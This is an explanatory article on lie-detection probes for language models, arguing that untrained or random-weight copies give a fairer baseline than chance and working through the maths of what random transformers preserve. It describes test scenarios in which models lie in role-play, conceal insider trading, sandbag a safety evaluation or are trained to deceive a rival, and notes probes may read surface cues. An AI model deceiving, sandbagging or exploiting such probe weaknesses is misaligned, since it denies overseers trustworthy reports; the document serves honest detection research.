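# Untrained language models as a baseline for lie-detection probes

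## Lie-detection probes and why chance is the wrong comparison

A lie-detection probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and labels the model's text as honest or deceptive. AI safety researchers want these probes because a model's written output can look harmless when the process behind it is not. Several groups have built probes since 2023, and some score close to perfect on their test sets. Such a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same probe would score on an untrained copy of the model. An untrained copy has no beliefs and no wish to mislead anyone, but its internal numbers still depend on the input text, and the words in that text often reveal the correct label.

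### From words to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which has five tokens. The model turns each token into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the token and its position. At each of a series of layers, the model updates a token's list using that list and the lists of earlier tokens, so the numbers for "plays" can depend on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for". After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to estimate which token comes next.

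An activation, written h below, is the list of numbers that a network computes for a token at a given layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to the list it received. This running total is called the residual stream, and most probes take h from it. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, h has 8,192 entries at each of 80 layers. The model also uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so the activation for a word in its reply can contain information about everything before that word, including an instruction at the start of the conversation.

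A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from these activations while the language model itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, the dot means "multiply the pairs and add them up", and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Researchers mostly find w and b by logistic regression. This converts the score into a probability of deception, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and picks the weights that minimise the sum of −log p over the deceptive examples and −log(1 − p) over the honest ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. Nothing in the procedure refers to truth or belief. Any direction that separates the two piles will do. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe fitted to true and false sentences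 might settle on "true and commonly believed", or on "true and written in the style of Wikipedia", and score just as well on more sentences of the same sort.

The usual grade for a probe is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct alarms against false alarms as the alarm threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as one half. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) also counts ties this way. Perfect ranking gives 1.0, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair backwards.

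AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes, but it doesn't show how many lies a probe would catch in use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, a probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the falsified cases when the threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of neutral turns.

### Four things a probe might track

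A detector with a high score could be detecting that a statement is false, that the model believes it is false, that the model is lying, or that the model intends to deceive. These are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. Philosophers have described cases in which some occur without the others, and the table takes its cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On the traditional definition given there, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true.

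| Case | Statement is false | Speaker believes it false | Speaker is lying | Speaker intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man sincerely says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and is wrong | Yes | No | No | No |
| A prisoner invents a hiding place for a comrade, who happens to be there | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An actor delivers a false line on stage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
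| A woman who met her ex-boyfriend last night, asked if she has seen him, replies truthfully that he has been ill | No | No | No | Yes |
| A guilty witness denies the crime in the face of overwhelming evidence, expecting nobody to believe it | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |

Work on language models often leaves intent to deceive out of the definition of lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a model as lying when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, and note that everyday usage typically also requires deceptive intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus more narrowly on strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest errors and known falsehoods told without a deceptive aim. In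 what follows, intent to deceive means the aim of making someone believe what the speaker takes to be false.

A language model can process a falsehood that it never asserted. Truth probes, which separate true statements from false ones, typically learn from sentences that researchers supplied, so even a model that represents "Rome is the name of a country" as false is not lying when it processes the sentence. Researchers also need a convention for what a model believes, because it can play a flat-earther as readily as an astronomer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measures lying against what the default assistant persona consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. The actor's case is common in this field, since researchers often obtain deceptive text by asking a model to play a deceiver. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether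 such a model intends to deceive or is simply following instructions inside a fiction.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) trained truth probes on ordinary true and false sentences, then tested them in the same models on honest answers, lies, and answers that mislead without being false. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 84% of the lies, but only 54% of the misleading answers and 23% of the honest ones. Training on short question-and-answer dialogues raised the figure for misleading answers to 74%.

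Falsity is the only one of the four properties that researchers can check directly. They infer the others from behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which takes its transcripts from a dataset called Liars' Bench, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Correct answers elsewhere stand in for belief, and the instruction is the nearest thing to evidence of intent. A probe fitted to these labels could learn to detect any part of this definition.

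Jayabahu built a game in which a system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally turns the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those turns could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival turn in the evaluation. The ally-fitted probe then scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival turns, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe fitted on ally and rival turns together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was recoverable from them. But the prompt states the bit outright, so even the perfect probe may only be reading a retained copy of the input.

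### One deception probe from start to finish

A deception probe learns to separate honest from deceptive responses or contexts. Many later papers test or adapt the probe from Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn.

The probe's training data are short factual sentences. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed each one in the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the honest instruction as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world"; the other instruction replaces "an honest person" with "a deceptive person" (von Klinski and colleagues give the word as "dishonest"). The model does not write the sentences, and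 the label records only which instruction came before them.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then ran these conversations through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and saved the residual-stream activation at each token of the reply except the last five. Dropping the end leaves text such as "The blue whale is the", which stops before the word that makes the sentence true or false. Cooney and colleagues instead describe cutting the last five words and training on only the last five tokens of the remainder. Logistic regression, with every token as a separate example, gives the direction w. The probe's score for a new reply is the average of its scores for each token. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they used activations from layer 22.

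The tests were quite unlike the training facts. In some, Llama played characters with a reason to lie. In others, it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. AUROC on these held-out tests ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

The share of deceptive replies that the probe catches is less certain. The original figure for the role-playing set was 96%, at a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold using single tokens pooled across replies instead of each reply's average. Correcting the error lowered the figure to 73.2% but did not affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Results on other models and data are weaker. Natarajan and colleagues used the same recipe on Gemma-2-9B and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets, with 0.984 on one and 0.374 on another.

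Natarajan and colleagues think that probes of this type capture intent. They trained 2,000 of them and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They argue that the probe has to rely on the intention the instruction produces, because the reply is identical under both instructions and stops before it becomes true or false. But one context contains the word "honest" and the other "deceptive", and later activations carry traces of earlier tokens. A direction that tracked only which word had appeared would therefore fit the training labels without representing intention. More generally, von Klinski and colleagues point out that the system prompt alone predicts the label in the training data of several lie-detection probes.

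The probe's transfer to insider trading counts against the simplest version of this worry, because those transcripts do not just repeat the training instructions. The worry remains, though, because the test transcripts may contain cues of their own. Apollo Research raised a related doubt. The probe fired far less on ordinary chat, which suggested that it partly detects text about deception, and it raised false alarms on some honest replies.

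### From chance to the floor

Comparing a probe's AUROC of 0.96 with 0.5 can make it look more impressive than it is, because 0.5 is the score of a detector with no information at all. A probe always has some information, because the model computes its activations from the text, and anything in the text that correlates with the label can show up in them.

A transcript alone can be enough to detect deception. Apollo Research gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, without access to Llama's activations. In *AgentDecept*, the deceptive model was Google's Gemini, but the 0.979 came from a probe on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed Gemini's logs. Whatever the probe picked up, GLM had recovered it from the text of those logs.

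GPT-4o and GLM are at least competent readers. A far cruder one can still beat chance comfortably. Suppose, as an invented example, that the word "secretly" appears in 70% of the deceptive texts in some dataset and in 10% of the honest ones. It is then a lexical cue, a word or phrase that predicts the label whatever the model believes. Score each text 1 if it contains the word and 0 if it does not, and draw a deceptive and an honest text at random:

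- Only the deceptive text has the word in 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 of draws, and the ranking is right.
- Both have it, or neither does, in 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.34 of draws. These are ties and contribute half, 0.17.
- Only the honest text has it in the remaining 0.03, and the ranking is wrong.

The AUROC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. Suppose a probe on a trained model scores 0.90 on this dataset. That is 0.40 above chance, but detecting a single word would already give 0.30 of that, so the probe's gain over single-word detection is 0.10.

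Real datasets contain many such cues, in length and topic as well as vocabulary, and nobody can list them all in advance. The alternative is to fit the probe to a network that has the cues and little else. One candidate is a random-weight model, which has the trained model's architecture but weights that someone drew at random or shuffled, with no training afterwards. Another is an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved in the first part of its pretraining, before it has learned the facts at issue. Put the same texts through, collect activations in the same way and fit the same kind of probe. The score it reaches is the floor, and the gap is what the trained model adds:

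gap = AUROC on the trained model − floor

If the word "secretly" is the only useful cue that the untrained copy preserves, the floor in the example is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. The floor would be higher if the copy also preserved other cues, and lower if it garbled the word.

The use of untrained networks as a baseline is older than deception probes. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes studies that trained classifiers on randomised networks and found a good deal of decodable information even in random features. Belinkov concludes that scores on learned features should be interpreted with this in mind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain scan that seemed to find neural activity in a dead fish, turns the comparison into a significance test. When applied to probing, the test removes some false discoveries and substantially shrinks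 the measured effects.

Apollo Research does not list an untrained Llama among the comparisons for its probe. The probe's score of 0.96 would be a gain of 0.41 if an untrained Llama scored 0.55, but only 0.03 if it scored 0.93. Interpreting such scores therefore requires knowing how well truth probes and deception probes do on untrained models, and whether the gain after training comes from an intention to deceive or from something else a model acquires in training, such as knowledge of the facts.

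## What a network with random weights preserves about a sentence

An untrained transformer preserves which words a text contains fairly accurately, and their order less accurately. It has no information about whether the text is true beyond what the words themselves provide. We can see why by following the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" through a network with random weights. For simplicity, we treat each of its six words as a single token.

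### From random vectors to a weighted word count

The network first looks up an embedding for each token, and before training every embedding is a row of random numbers. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) follows the convention of OpenAI's GPT-2 and draws each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The row for "France" is therefore no more related to the row for "Paris" than to the row for "spoon".

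Random token vectors are nonetheless easy to tell apart, because any two are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles). The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. For two random vectors with d entries, it typically falls within about 1/√d of zero, which is 0.036 for the 768 entries of a small GPT-2 and 0.011 for the 8,192 entries of Llama-3.3-70B. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) use the same property in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, where the token vectors of the models they study are nearly orthogonal and similar in length at initialization.

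This makes it possible to recover word counts from a sum. Suppose the activation h were simply the sum of the vectors of all the words in the text. Write n_t for the number of times word t occurs and e_t for its vector. The probe's score is then

w·h + b = Σ n_t (w·e_t) + b

The probe is a linear classifier on word counts, with w·e_t as the weight on word t. If the dataset has no more distinct words than h has entries, the random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so fitting the probe can give each word any weight. With a larger vocabulary, the weights can't all be set independently.

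Each layer of a transformer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and residual connections add the output of each part to a running total that starts as the token's embedding. The embedding therefore stays in the sum through every layer, though its share shrinks as the layers add to it.

Attention moves information between tokens by giving each one a weighted average of vectors from itself and earlier tokens, after multiplying them by a matrix. In a trained model the attention weights depend on content, so the token "Paris" might draw mostly on "France". In an untrained model the scores that determine these weights are all close to zero, so the weights are nearly equal. Chowdhury (2026) models this in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* as a plain average, where token number i gives a weight of 1/i to itand each earlier token. "Paris" is the sixth token, so it gives about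 a sixth of the weight to each word of the sentence. The matrix is also random, and it turns each word's vector into another random vector that is again nearly orthogonal to the rest.

Each further layer averages the previous layer's averages, so the tokens' shares are no longer equal. The table shows these shares for the last token of a four-token text. In the bottom row, each layer adds half of the token's existing vector to half of the average, as a simple stand-in for residual connections.

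| Share in the last token's activation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers of averaging | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half residual | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The first token is preserved better than tokens in the middle because it is part of every average that later tokens pass on. The last token is also preserved better, but only because of the residual connection.

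Chowdhury derived this U-shape for any depth and checked it on an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open-weight model with 24 layers, by measuring how strongly a small change to each input vector would move the final activation. The inputs were 2,048 tokens long. The formula leaves out the MLPs, but its ranking of positions matched the full network's with a correlation of 0.99. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the pretrained network's curve had spikes at the joins, while the untrained network's curve stayed smooth. A word's share of the influence in an untrained network thus depends on its position and hardly at all on which word it is. Chowdhury measured influence rather than probe accuracy, but a probe can only use words that influence the activation.

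A word's signal weakens relative to the noise as the text gets longer, but slowly enough to matter little for ordinary inputs. If word vectors have length 1, each word in a plain average over i different words contributes 1/i along its own direction. The other words together add random noise of about 1/√(i·d) in that direction, where d is the network's width. The signal is therefore about √(d/i) times the noise, or about nine times for a 100-token text in a network as wide as Llama-3.3-70B.

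The MLP works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a random matrix, applies a function that lets positive numbers through and suppresses most negative ones, and multiplies the result by a second random matrix. Because the function treats positive and negative numbers differently, its outputs don't average out to zero, and this shifts the vectors of every text in the same direction. Li and colleagues attribute to this shift untrained models' tendency to predict the same token for many different inputs. They fed 2,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained GPT-2 and recorded its top prediction for the next token. One token came first 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token would under random guessing. A larger GPT-2, with 1.2 billion weights, had the same top prediction for 10.2% of its 1,024-token inputs. The random seed determines which token a network predicts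 most often.

This shared direction does little direct harm to a probe because it adds roughly the same amount to every score, which the constant b can cancel. However, it makes the activations of different texts more alike, so a probe with a strong penalty on large weights may miss the differences that remain. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts get different last-token activations with probability 1 when the weights come from a continuous distribution. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. One hand-built network that separates the prompts rules out the first case. The theorem guarantees no minimum distance, however, and two activations can differ in ways that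 a linear probe cannot use.

### How the choice of token changes the input

A probe on an untrained transformer works much like a classifier on word counts, with each word weighted by its position. The probe's results depend on which token's activation researchers choose to give it.

"The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" have identical activations at "is", the fifth token, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. At the sixth token, "Paris" or "Rome" contributes its own vector directly, and the earlier words contribute through attention. If the sentence ends with a full stop and the probe uses that token, the direct contribution is the same for every sentence, and all the informative words contribute through the attention averages.

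Many probes average over tokens instead. The average of a linear probe's scores equals its score on the average activation, so this too amounts to a weighted word count. In the four-token example, after one layer of attention, averaging over all the tokens again gives the words shares of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06 in the attention part. The direct part adds an equal share for each word, so early words still weigh more than late ones. This could matter for a dataset whose honest and deceptive texts open differently.

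Some information about order also survives. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) measured an adjacency score, which is high when tokens near each other have similar vectors. In a randomly initialized model, the score was 0.39 for the embeddings and at least 0.84 after the first attention layer. Attention averages over the tokens so far, and the averages at the tenth and eleventh tokens are similar because they share ten tokens. A word also affects the vector differently as the current token than as an earlier one, because attention first passes the earlier word through a random matrix. A linear probe at the last token can use this difference to tell "Ann trusts Bob" from "Bob trusts Ann".

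The averages also include the instructions. If Apollo Research's training conversations are run through a random-weight Llama, one layer of averaging at the fortieth token still gives the word "deceptive" in the instruction a share of 1/40. By the formula above, its signal is about 14 times the noise, so a probe should be able to separate the honest and deceptive versions even though the model is untrained.

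### Why a sum of words cannot separate true from false

A weighted word count has a hard limit, and four statements are enough to show it. Let s be the total contribution of the words "The capital of … is", and let F, I, P and R be the contributions of France, Italy, Paris and Rome. Each country always stands in the fourth place and each city in the sixth, so the position weights are already part of these vectors. If the activation is a sum, the four statements give

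- France–Paris (true): s + F + P
- Italy–Rome (true): s + I + R
- France–Rome (false): s + F + R
- Italy–Paris (false): s + I + P

The two true activations add up to 2s + F + I + P + R, and so do the two false ones. A linear score respects addition, so for every choice of w and b,

score(France–Paris) + score(Italy–Rome) = score(France–Rome) + score(Italy–Paris)

If some threshold c separated the statements, with both true ones above it and both false ones below, the left side would be greater than 2c and the right side less than 2c. But the two sides are equal, so no such threshold exists, whatever the probe's weights and however wide the network.

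The same equation fixes the AUROC on these four statements at exactly 0.5. The two true scores have the same sum as the two false scores, so both pairs have the same midpoint and one pair lies inside the other. If the true scores are the outer pair, one is higher than both false scores and the other is lower than both. If they are the inner pair, each is higher than one false score and lower than the other. Either way, the true score is higher in two of the four comparisons between a true and a false statement.

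Holding out one statement makes the probe perform worse. Suppose a probe trained on every statement except Italy–Rome gives France–Paris a score of +1 and each of the two false statements a score of −1, with zero as the threshold. The equation then forces the score of Italy–Rome to be −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. The probe classifies the held-out true statement as false, more confidently than it does either of the false ones. A floor below 0.5 can therefore occur without a bug.

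The derivation depends on the fact that every country and city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. If Paris appeared mostly in true statements and Rome mostly in false ones, a probe would score well by giving Paris a positive weight, without using any information about capitals.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) apply nearly the same argument to a trained network in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Their toy transformer has one layer, attends equally to all tokens so far, and processes a subject such as "France" followed by an attribute such as "Paris". Their proof takes two true and two false pairs, assumes a separator exists, and adds the resulting inequalities to reach a contradiction. The contradiction holds for any values of the trained coefficients, so training alone cannot make the true pairs separable from the false ones as long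 as the output remains a sum.

A linear probe can read truth from the toy network's activation once the network normalizes it, dividing it by its length. Training makes the contributions of a subject and its correct attribute cancel each other. A wrong attribute leaves both contributions in place, which makes the activation longer. With the coefficients in the equations set to 1 and equal position terms, the length is √2 for a true pair and √3 for a false one. One component of the activation is 1 for every pair before the division, and afterwards it is 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones. A network with random weights also normalizes its activation, but the contributions don't cancel. Their sum, F + P, has squared length |F|² + |P|² + 2F·P, and in an untrained network the last term is a small random number unrelated to whether the pair is true.

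### What nonlinear layers add

The MLPs break the sum in a similar way, because a single unit can respond to two words together but to neither word alone. Suppose a unit adds 1 if the statement contains "France" and 1 if it contains "Paris", subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 for France–Paris and 0 for the other three statements. A second unit could do the same for Italy–Rome, and a linear probe that added the two outputs would separate the true statements from the false ones.

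A wide random network has thousands of random mixtures, and some weighted combination of them will often work in place of such units, even though nobody built them in. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, trace this idea to a 1965 result by Thomas Cover. Mapping a classification problem nonlinearly into a high-dimensional space makes a linear boundary more likely to exist, provided that the points do not fill the space densely. A probe with enough dimensions can therefore fit its training labels even when word counts are useless, in effect by memorizing which combinations came with which label.

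Zhong and Andreas found that a readout from a random network can be much more accurate on combinations it was trained on than on new ones. They gave random two-layer transformers pairs of numbers from 0 to 198 and asked for the sum modulo 199, the remainder after dividing the sum by 199. In one version they trained only the final layer, which turns the last activation into an answer and is in effect a linear probe with 199 possible labels. It got 47.9% of the training pairs right but only 0.4% of the test pairs, about the 0.5% expected from guessing.

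Their better-known result is that random transformers reach 100% on this task and on three others, including finding a marked item in a long list. This should not raise expectations for a probe on a random-weight model, because those networks had trained input embeddings and a trained final layer. Training the embeddings fits the representation of each number to the data, which a probe on frozen activations cannot do. Even with trained embeddings, small transformers with random inner layers got only 4.5% right on a task of memorizing random associations, against 80.5% for fully trained ones.

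Making a random network wider cannot supply facts missing from the probe's training set. Suppose there were a second world, identical to ours except that Rome is the capital of France and Paris the capital of Italy. A probe trained on statements about other countries would have the same random weights, activations and training labels to work with in both worlds. It would therefore give the same scores to the four test statements that pair Paris or Rome with France or Italy. Every answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so accuracy averaged over the two is exactly 50%. To do reliably better than chance, the system needs knowledge of the actual world, or the labels need to follow a pattern that extends to new cases.

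Such patterns are common, and some look like knowledge. For example, "51 is larger than 36" is true because the first number minus the second is positive, and that difference is a sum with one term per word. At the last token, a probe can give each number a positive weight as the earlier word and a negative weight as the current one. It can learn these weights from labelled comparisons and then judge new pairs of the same numbers, even though the network never learned arithmetic. High accuracy on unseen statements therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned facts.

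Information can also enter through the prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that prompting can make a fully random transformer reproduce a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known values and counting the nearest examples most. The random weights contain no information about what to predict, so it has to come from the prompt.

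### Early results on random encoders

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear probes throughout a small image network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Before any training, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% on the network's random features. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer cannot add information about its input. The random layers only transformed the pixels into a form that suited a linear classifier, which is the effect Cover described.

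Work on sentences followed in 2018, mostly with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word and updates a running state. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested sentence encoders on ten tasks, with 100,000 training sentences for each. One task was to tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. An untrained LSTM scored 88.8% when they took the maximum of each feature over the sentence, but 43.8% when they used only the last state, so the choice of position made a large difference here too. Training often lowered the score. With the maximum over the sentence, the same network scored 58.3% after learning to translate English into French and 17.5% after learning to reproduce its input.

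In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained classifiers to label each word's part of speech from the states of bidirectional LSTMs. The best trained network reached 97.0% and an untrained one 93.8%, while always choosing a word's most frequent label gave 89.9%. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was recovering the neighbouring words from the random states and memorizing which label went with which combination. In support of this, untrained networks beat all the trained ones at identifying neighbouring words. Also, when Zhang and Bowman cut the classifier's training data to 1%, the untrained network's best layer fell to 79.5%, below the most-frequent-label baseline of 81.8%, while the best trained network still reached 94.8%. The gap between the trained and untrained networks grew from about 3 points to 15 although neither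 network had changed, so an untrained baseline depends on the amount of probe training data as well as on the model.

Wieting and Kiela turned random encoders into a standard baseline. They combined pretrained word vectors with random networks and trained only a logistic regression on top. Over ten tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognizing paraphrases, a trained encoder called InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points. Another trained encoder, SkipThought, took about a month to train and did 0.4 points worse than the best random one. The random encoders identified which word from a fixed list appeared in a sentence 92% to 97% of the time. They scored just under 50%, about chance, at detecting whether someone had replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one, which requires a sense of meaning. The trained encoders scored only 53.0% and 54.5% on that task.

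On that last task, Conneau and colleagues reported 73.3% for an untrained LSTM and suggested that the architecture had some built-in advantage. But with the maximum over the sentence, six of their seven trained LSTMs also scored between 73% and 74%, and with the last state all of them scored between 49% and 56%. This suggests that the high score came from taking the maximum. Wieting and Kiela describe an artifact that could explain the pattern. Software often pads sentences with zeros so that it can process several together, and taking the maximum over the padding replaces negative features with zeros in some sentences. In one set of film reviews, this affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those were positive reviews. The artifact may not account for the 73%, but a fault of this kind raises the scores of trained and untrained networks alike, so an untrained baseline can help expose it.

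Conneau's and Wieting and Kiela's main experiments used pretrained word vectors and randomized only the encoder, so the networks already had a good deal of information about what words mean. When Wieting and Kiela made the word vectors random as well, the best random encoder lost 5.4 points on average, and 9.3 on one sentiment task. Random vectors don't let a classifier treat a new word like similar words it saw in training, as pretrained vectors do. Longer vectors recovered part of the loss. When random word vectors were simply pooled, accuracy on film reviews rose from 62.9% with 300 entries per word to 71.8% with 4,096, which is consistent with the classifier needing more entries to give each word its own weight. The baseline for a language model will therefore depend on whether its embeddings are also random and on how wide it is.

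## Which untrained model to compare with

Researchers can make an untrained copy of a language model in several ways, and the baseline depends on which they choose. Some copies keep only the identity of each word, while others also keep what the model learned about word meanings, or the typical size of its weights. If a probe does better on the trained model than on a copy, the difference can only come from something the copy lacks, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which copy they used.

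### Copies in which every weight is random

The most literal untrained version of a model is its step-0 checkpoint, which holds the weights from just before the first training step. Many developers don't publish this checkpoint, but it is available for Pythia, a family of open language models often used in interpretability research. If a probe is more accurate on the trained model than on the step-0 checkpoint, the difference is the combined effect of everything that training changed.

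Training also changes the size of the weights, which alone can alter what a network preserves. An attention score depends on the product of two weight matrices, so doubling the weights in both makes the scores four times as large. The network converts these scores to attention weights with an exponential, so a token whose score is 0.5 higher than another's gets e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as much attention. If that difference becomes four times as large, the token gets e^2, or about 7.4, times as much. A random network with large weights can therefore concentrate on a few tokens that happen to match instead of averaging evenly over the text.

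Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, kept the overall size of the weights fixed by redrawing each one from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of its trained matrix. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix preserves their whole distribution, including a few very large values. Researchers have tested truth probes on a LLaMA-2-13B shuffled in this way. The two methods should usually give similar floors, because each output of a layer is a sum over hundreds or thousands of weights. Such a sum depends mostly on the weights' mean and variance, unless a few very large weights dominate it.

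Neither method preserves how much more a trained matrix can amplify some directions than others. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix in which each entry is +1 or −1 can stretch one vector to 1,000 times its length if the signs follow a regular pattern. After the entries are shuffled, the matrix stretches no vector by more than about 63 times (2√1,000). A copy with matched weights can therefore process a cue quite differently from the trained model, even though the weights have the same average size.

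Probes on a trained model can fail to clearly outperform probes on fully random copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test on BERT, an early transformer from Google, in which linear probes labelled film reviews as positive or negative. At every layer, the probe on the trained model did much better than guessing, but its accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on 100 copies with randomly redrawn weights. Its advantage over them did grow in the later layers.

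### Copies that keep part of what the model learned

Researchers can instead keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the attention and MLP layers. Similar words then still have similar vectors, but the model loses everything it learned about combining words. If a probe does better on the fully trained model than on this copy, the trained layers contribute something beyond the meanings of individual words.

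This copy can retain facts as well as meanings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also tested a linear probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations for their names. With the trained embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.45). Passing the embeddings through randomized blocks lowered R² only to about 0.38 by the last layer. Trained blocks did slightly better than random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far larger than the variation among 100 random copies, but most of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

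The same could happen with a truth probe. Normalization makes the four statements about Paris, Rome, France and Italy separable if the summed word vectors differ in length between true and false pairs, and trained embeddings can create that difference. Suppose that each word vector has length 1, that a country and its own capital have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that other pairs have a similarity of 0. The sum of the two vectors has squared length 3 for a true pair and 2 for a false one. If every activation also has a shared component of size 1 at right angles to the word vectors, normalization changes that component to 0.50 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones.

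If the comparison model has untrained blocks but keeps its trained embeddings, a probe could still use word associations learned in training. This would work best at a full stop, where the same random attention matrix carries both associated words and roughly preserves the angle between them. Subtracting the probe's score on this model from its score on the fully trained one would then remove part of what the trained model knows. Trained embeddings are therefore a poor choice for testing whether a model knows any facts, but a good one for testing whether its layers do more than pass on word associations.

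Depending on the step, an early checkpoint may have learned word frequencies, word similarities and some grammar, but few of the facts at issue. It is the only one of these copies that can lack factual knowledge but still have some competence in the language. The step is hard to choose. If the checkpoint has already learned some of the facts, the gap in probe scores will be too small, and if it has barely started to learn, it is little different from step 0. Researchers can check how many of the facts a checkpoint has learned by testing whether it completes the statements correctly. Probe scores from a series of Pythia checkpoints are more informative than a score from any single one, because they show when the gap appears.

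A narrower test is to redraw one block and leave the others trained, which shows how far a result depends on that block.

### Rotated activations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations among its comparisons. A rotation multiplies every activation h by a matrix Q that preserves all lengths and angles. It costs almost nothing, because the researcher can apply it to saved activations. For a linear probe that the researcher fits again after the rotation, however, it cannot provide a floor. If w was the best direction before, Qw is the best direction afterwards, since

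(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h

Every score stays the same, and so does the usual penalty on large weights, because Qw is as long as w. The AUROC doesn't change and the gap is zero, however much the model knows. (The equality is only approximate if the procedure first rescales each entry of h separately.)

Rotation mixes the entries of h, so it is useful for testing claims about individual entries, such as the claim that one neuron responds to lies. It also has an effect if the researcher keeps the old probe, because the score becomes w·(Qh), which is the score of a randomly chosen direction on the original activations.

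### Sparse autoencoders on random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues compared several of these copies using sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction, or latent, corresponds to one recognizable feature of the text. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as an activation has entries and 32 latents active at a time.

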